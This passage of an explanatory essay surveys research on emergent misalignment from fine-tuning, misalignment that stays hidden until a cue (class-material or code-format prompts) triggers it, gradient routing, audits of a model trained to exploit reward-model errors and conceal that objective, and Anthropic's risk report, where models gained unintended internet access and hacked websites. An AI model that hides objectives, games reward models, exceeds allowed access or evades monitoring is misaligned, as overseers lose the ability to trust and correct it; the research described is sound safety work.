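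Li and colleagues argue that this pattern is evidence against the persona explanation. When they told normal models to be evil, how harmful the answers were did not consistently depend on how similar the prompt was to the training data. But an instruction to be evil applies equally to every subject, whereas fine-tuning could strengthen a persona most in situations that resemble the training examples. So the pattern is compatible with a persona that some prompts activate more than others.

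Their other finding is stronger evidence against a single misalignment direction. In one model, the directions from training on bad medical and financial advice were very similar, with a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. The cosine between the directions for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Ablating the medical direction cut the medical model's misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent. The heads that Haseeb and Tahir found may therefore be common to models trained on bad advice, but not to all misaligned models.

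A single misalignment rate can also hide differences in what has changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out questions from the training domain. For each kind, they measured how much of the remaining room for bad behavior the fine-tuning had used up:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

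If a model deceived people in 20 percent of answers before fine-tuning and 60 percent after, the rate rose by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so Δ is 0.5. Averaged over all behaviors and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's figure may partly reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tests fell by almost 7 percentage points. Qwen's may be low because low-rank adaptation reaches less of its unusual architecture.

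Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Gemma-4-31B's average Δ was only 0.079, but its Δ for deception was 0.425. If a single persona caused all the changes, we would expect the behaviors to rise and fall together more closely. Fine-tuning may strengthen different mixtures of personas, or it may cause both a general shift in character and spillover specific to each dataset.

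### Framing the training data

Developers can limit the broad effect by changing how they present the bad examples. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction that calls for the unwanted trait during training and leave it out afterwards. In a simple test, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

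Tan and colleagues then trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Broad misalignment fell sharply, though the models still learned to write insecure code. An instruction of similar form that did not mention the flaws did not have this effect. They suggest that the right instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general character. This fits the inference account and would also explain why educational code seemed harmless.

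But the misalignment may only be hidden. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational code and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they put the same questions in a prompt about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed no clear effect of this kind. Inoculated models also misbehaved under some harmless instructions, including one to be truthful.

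Mixing good examples with bad ones can hide misalignment too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25 percent when a prompt asked it to fill in its answer as a piece of code. Wang and colleagues had found that about 200 good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's behavior, but they did not test the model with cues like this.

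A model can even learn to misbehave in only one kind of situation if its training data include bad behavior in that situation and good behavior in others. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. The models behaved well on ordinary questions. But when asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, a GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time after training on data in which 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous.

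## Can developers build values they can inspect and change?

Nadaf could block a harmful persona during training but could not cut it out of the finished weights. Developers who want to read and replace an AI's values might therefore do better to plan for this before training. They could build the goal as a separate component, or train an ordinary network so that a chosen tendency collects in weights they picked in advance. If they do neither, they have to look for the values in the finished network.

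### A goal component by design

An AI with a separate goal component would work like Agent A. A world model that predicts the results of possible actions would replace the map, and an objective that scores those results would replace the table.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a general AI of this kind in 2022. Engineers would write its basic costs, which learning could not alter, and a "critic" would learn to predict future costs. Marblestone notes in Asterisk that this design overlaps substantially with Byrnes's division of the brain into steering and learning subsystems.

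Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, is a small working example. A user gives the system a photograph of the result they want from a robot arm, such as a cup on a plate. The planner simulates sequences of movements in the world model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the photograph. The user can change the goal by supplying a new photograph, without retraining the model. Meta reported success rates of 65 to 80 percent at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects, but planning each movement took about 16 seconds.

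This works because a picture can show the goal. An objective can only score what the world model represents, so an engineer who wanted an AI not to deceive people would need a way to measure deception. She would probably have to train a network to do that, then work out what it classified as deception. A capable planner might also exploit the network's mistakes, as a chatbot can exploit a reward model's. Byrnes argues in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that there is no principled line between finding a clever solution nobody thought of and exploiting a loophole in the objective.

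Another difficulty is that if engineers changed the basic costs, the critic would keep predicting the old ones until it learned the new ones. Until then, the AI would resemble Agent C, whose table was easy to edit but whose routes all led to cheese. A planner without a critic could switch goals at once, but it would need far more computation because it would have to work through long plans to the end.

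Developers don't build large language models this way. A model can learn to predict text without a separate planner or world model, and whatever planning it learns is stored in the same weights as everything else. Marblestone cites computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that simple, general methods with enormous computing power and data outperform hand-crafted designs. Explicit world models remain common in game playing and robotics, where the goal is usually easy to state.

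A chatbot's written instructions are the closest thing it has to a goal component. Anyone can read and replace them in seconds. But the trained weights determine how the model interprets instructions and when it refuses them, so developers still need to know what values the weights encode.

### Training a tendency into a chosen place

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which examples change which parts of a network. Alex Turner was one of the team, and this is the method that led him to raise his estimate of what genes can access. It has four steps:

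1. Developers choose a part of the network and label some training examples as belonging there.
2. The network processes every example with all its parts, as usual.
3. When the training algorithm works backwards from the error to decide how to change the weights, a mask blocks the changes that a labeled example would make outside the chosen part.
4. After training, developers can delete the chosen part or turn it up or down.

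The mask acts on *gradients*, which measure how much a small change in a unit's output would change the error. The algorithm calculates them from the end of the network to the beginning:

gradient at v = Σ α × (gradient at u) × (effect of v on u)

The sum runs over all units u that receive v's output. In ordinary training, α is always 1. Suppose v sends its output to two units, one inside the chosen part with a gradient of 2 and one outside it with a gradient of 3. If v's effect on each is 0.5, the gradient at v is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. If a mask sets α to 0 for the outside unit, the gradient at v is 1, and training adjusts v based only on its effect on the chosen part.

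In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights. The model keeps a list of numbers for each word, and they routed what it learned from predicting "California" to a single number in that list. Raising that number made the model write about California. The number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those words.

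The team calls this *absorption*. Once the chosen part has learned something useful, it also helps the network predict related examples that nobody labeled. This lowers the error on those examples, so training does less to teach the same thing to other parts of the network. Absorption gives routing an advantage over filtering unwanted material out of the training data, because a filter does nothing about material it fails to recognize.

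In a larger test, researchers trained a model with 700 million weights, routed 20 words such as "virus" and "genome" to 80 units in each of eight layers, and then deleted those units. The prediction error rose by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology, but by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. The removal became selective only after the researchers briefly retrained the model on ordinary text. They then trained it on two of the hazardous texts to see how much it could relearn. The error ended up 0.18 above its original level on hazardous biology and only 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

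The experiment that came closest to training a value used a five-by-five grid with a diamond on one square and a ghost on another. The researchers wanted an agent that would go to diamonds and avoid ghosts. But the training program could identify only some of the squares the agent reached, and the agent could see which ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning penalized the agent for reaching ghosts that the program could identify. The agent learned to avoid those ghosts and to visit nearby ones that the program could not identify.

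Cloud and colleagues then built an agent from two small networks, one for diamonds and one for ghosts, and a gate that mixed their outputs. When the program identified a diamond or a ghost, only the network for that object learned from the episode. Both networks could learn from the other episodes. After training, the researchers steered the agent with the diamond network alone. With 5 percent of squares open to identification, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many.

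The agent's pursuit of ghosts was therefore localized and separable. Unlike in Agent A, though, each of the two networks takes in the whole grid and produces moves, so it combines a goal with the skill of reaching it. Developers can switch off ghost-seeking, but they can't type in a third goal. The researchers call the setting simplistic and warn that a more complex AI may not behave coherently with a part missing.

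### From knowledge to behavior

Most later work has tried to remove knowledge more cleanly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called *selective gradient masking*, which divides the training text into three groups. Text labeled as unwanted changes only a reserved set of weights. The method switches those weights off for text labeled as wanted, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabeled text trains the whole network.

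The team trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved some of the weights for biology. At any given level of other knowledge, deleting those weights left the model knowing less biology than leaving the biology articles out of training did. The deletion was also hard to undo. The model needed further training on 92 million words and word fragments to recover its biology, as many as a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had lost its biology through a standard method for removing knowledge after training needed only 13 million. The main drawback was that the model with reserved weights needed about 6 percent more computation to learn general knowledge.

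In another test, with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP units in each layer for Spanish. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This trend is encouraging, though even the largest model was tiny.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put different kinds of dangerous knowledge into separate modules. A developer could switch a module on for a trusted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else, without training two models. AE Studio (2026), the company where most of the team works, reports in a summary with the same title that the method worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, but describes the research as preliminary.

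Values are harder to route than knowledge. A classifier can recognize an article about viruses, but honesty is relevant to almost every subject, and the same sentence can be honest from one speaker and dishonest from another. Specific bad behaviors are more practical targets, because developers can label the episodes in which they catch them. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to behavior that reinforcement learning produces by accident.

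A tendency to exploit flaws in a reward is much closer to a value than knowledge of biology is. But removing that tendency doesn't give developers a good value, such as honesty, that they can read and replace, and none of these experiments built one. A removed tendency could also return. If developers deleted the ghost network and then trained the agent further with a reward for reaching ghosts, the rest of the agent could learn to seek them again.

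### Retargeting the search

Developers trained most existing models in the ordinary way, so they can look for the models' values only after training. The most ambitious plan for doing this is Wentworth's proposal to "retarget the search", in which researchers would write the model's own concept of what its developers want into the slot where its search process reads its goal.

The plan assumes that training produces a general search procedure with a goal slot. Wentworth expects this because large goals break down into many small ones. Someone planning a trip has to find a passport, book a train and pack a bag, and one search procedure that can handle all of these is more efficient than a separate procedure for each. Because the subgoal keeps changing, the procedure needs a slot to hold the current one.

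Some evidence suggests that language models have replaceable subgoals. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented the word "rabbit", and it then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit" and inserted one for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green".

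The model could evidently plan towards a word that someone else had chosen. But the word guided only one line, and the experiment does not show that the model's lasting values are stored in a similar slot. A search needs a slot only for things that change. Its subgoals change constantly, while its final goal may stay the same throughout training, so training could build the final goal into the search procedure itself. In that case, researchers could change the model's next step but not its final goal.

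### Audits for hidden objectives

Discovering a model's objective is a more modest aim than changing it. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover an objective that a model's creators had deliberately hidden. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, even where those scores were mistaken.

To instill the objective, the researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. It also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate behaviors. It did not disclose the objective when asked.

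Four teams that knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data identified the objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed to. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing answers, and examining features with sparse autoencoders.

This is good evidence that auditors do better when they have access to more than a model's answers. It is weaker evidence that they can locate an objective inside a network, because the training data contained documents that described the reward models' errors in plain English. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

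Later in 2025, Anthropic had AI agents investigate the same model. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. *AuditBench*, published in 2026, extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior. Its AI auditor did best with tools that only send prompts to a model, such as one that generates many varied prompts. Tools that read internal activity sometimes helped, but less.

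Researchers have also tried to describe a model's internal activity in words. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "activation oracles", language models that learn to answer questions about that activity. The researchers tested them on problems unlike those they were trained on, such as uncovering misalignment introduced by fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns Claude's activity into readable text. These tools could spare auditors from interpreting features one at a time, but a fluent explanation can be wrong, and auditors would need to intervene in the network to check it.

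### Finding a value and changing it

If an audit succeeded, developers would still have to change the value they had found. Hase and colleagues' result with facts suggests that knowing where the value is located may not help much. Later work indicates that how much it helps depends on what researchers locate. In 2024, Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and colleagues compared edits to the components that look up a fact with edits to components chosen by other methods, such as those with the largest effect on the answer. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question's form changed, and were harder to reverse with further training.

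A successful edit does not by itself show where a value is located. In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch studied attention heads that seemed to control a model's truthfulness, because editing them made its answers more truthful. When they searched for the best possible edit, randomly chosen heads worked just as well. Steering a model through its "honesty heads" is therefore weak evidence that honesty is located there, unless researchers search as thoroughly for edits to other heads and find that those work less well.

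Cloud and colleagues cite a third problem, which is that models can quickly relearn a concept after researchers remove the units that seemed to carry it. They suggest this may happen because it is so hard to identify exactly the right units in a trained network. Routing avoids that search because developers choose the location before training, but it only works for what they thought to route.

### Byrnes's doubts about interpretability

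Byrnes supports interpretability research but warns against relying on it to make a future brain-like AI safe. One reason is that some of what an AI learns may be as hard to put into words as the thousands of rules of thumb a charismatic salesperson uses. Cloud and colleagues argue that developers don't need to understand everything, because control over a few critical properties might be enough. That is plausible for knowledge of bioweapons but less convincing for deception, since a salesperson may use many of the same rules of thumb to charm customers and to mislead them.

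Byrnes also worries about the scale of the task. If each entry in an AI's model of the world needs careful study, millions of entries will take too much work. Having AI do this work reduces the labor more than the errors. Herbst and colleagues had a model describe the experts in mixture-of-experts networks, but Lasy and colleagues found that such descriptions missed most of what the experts did.

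A brain-like AI would also keep learning while it worked, and Byrnes asks whether developers would have to keep pausing it to examine its changing desires. Today's language models mostly avoid this problem because their weights stay fixed during use. Developers could also run probes continuously without pausing the AI, but they would need to check that the probes still worked. Gilg and colleagues' probe for the normal assistant failed after fine-tuning turned the model into a sadist.

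Finally, a company that kept pausing its AI could lose to a more careless competitor. Better science does not remove the incentive not to pause, although cheaper methods would weaken it and rules that bound every company could offset it. Shilov and colleagues' 6 percent of computation would cost little for a small model but a lot for a leading one. Byrnes adds that developers would have to deal with all four problems whether or not a brain-like AI was easier to read than a language model.

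### How much developers rely on inspection today

Anthropic does more interpretability research than most AI companies, but its case for the safety of its models does not depend mainly on reading their values. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models as of July were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Several of the report's arguments depend on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight without detection. If that is true, the absence of seriously bad behavior in tests and monitoring is reassuring. Anthropic also relies on automated monitoring, restricted computing environments and reviews of code changes.

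The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which refers to what a reasonable person would think of a model's computation if they fully understood it, perhaps with "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". By that definition, a model could be misaligned in ways that nobody can yet observe.

Mowshowitz thinks the evidence from natural language autoencoders gives some reassurance that models are not secretly recognizing tests and behaving better in them. He is less impressed by Anthropic's monitoring. In one set of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

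METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

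The review was fairly light, since the reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. Their main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as models become more capable.
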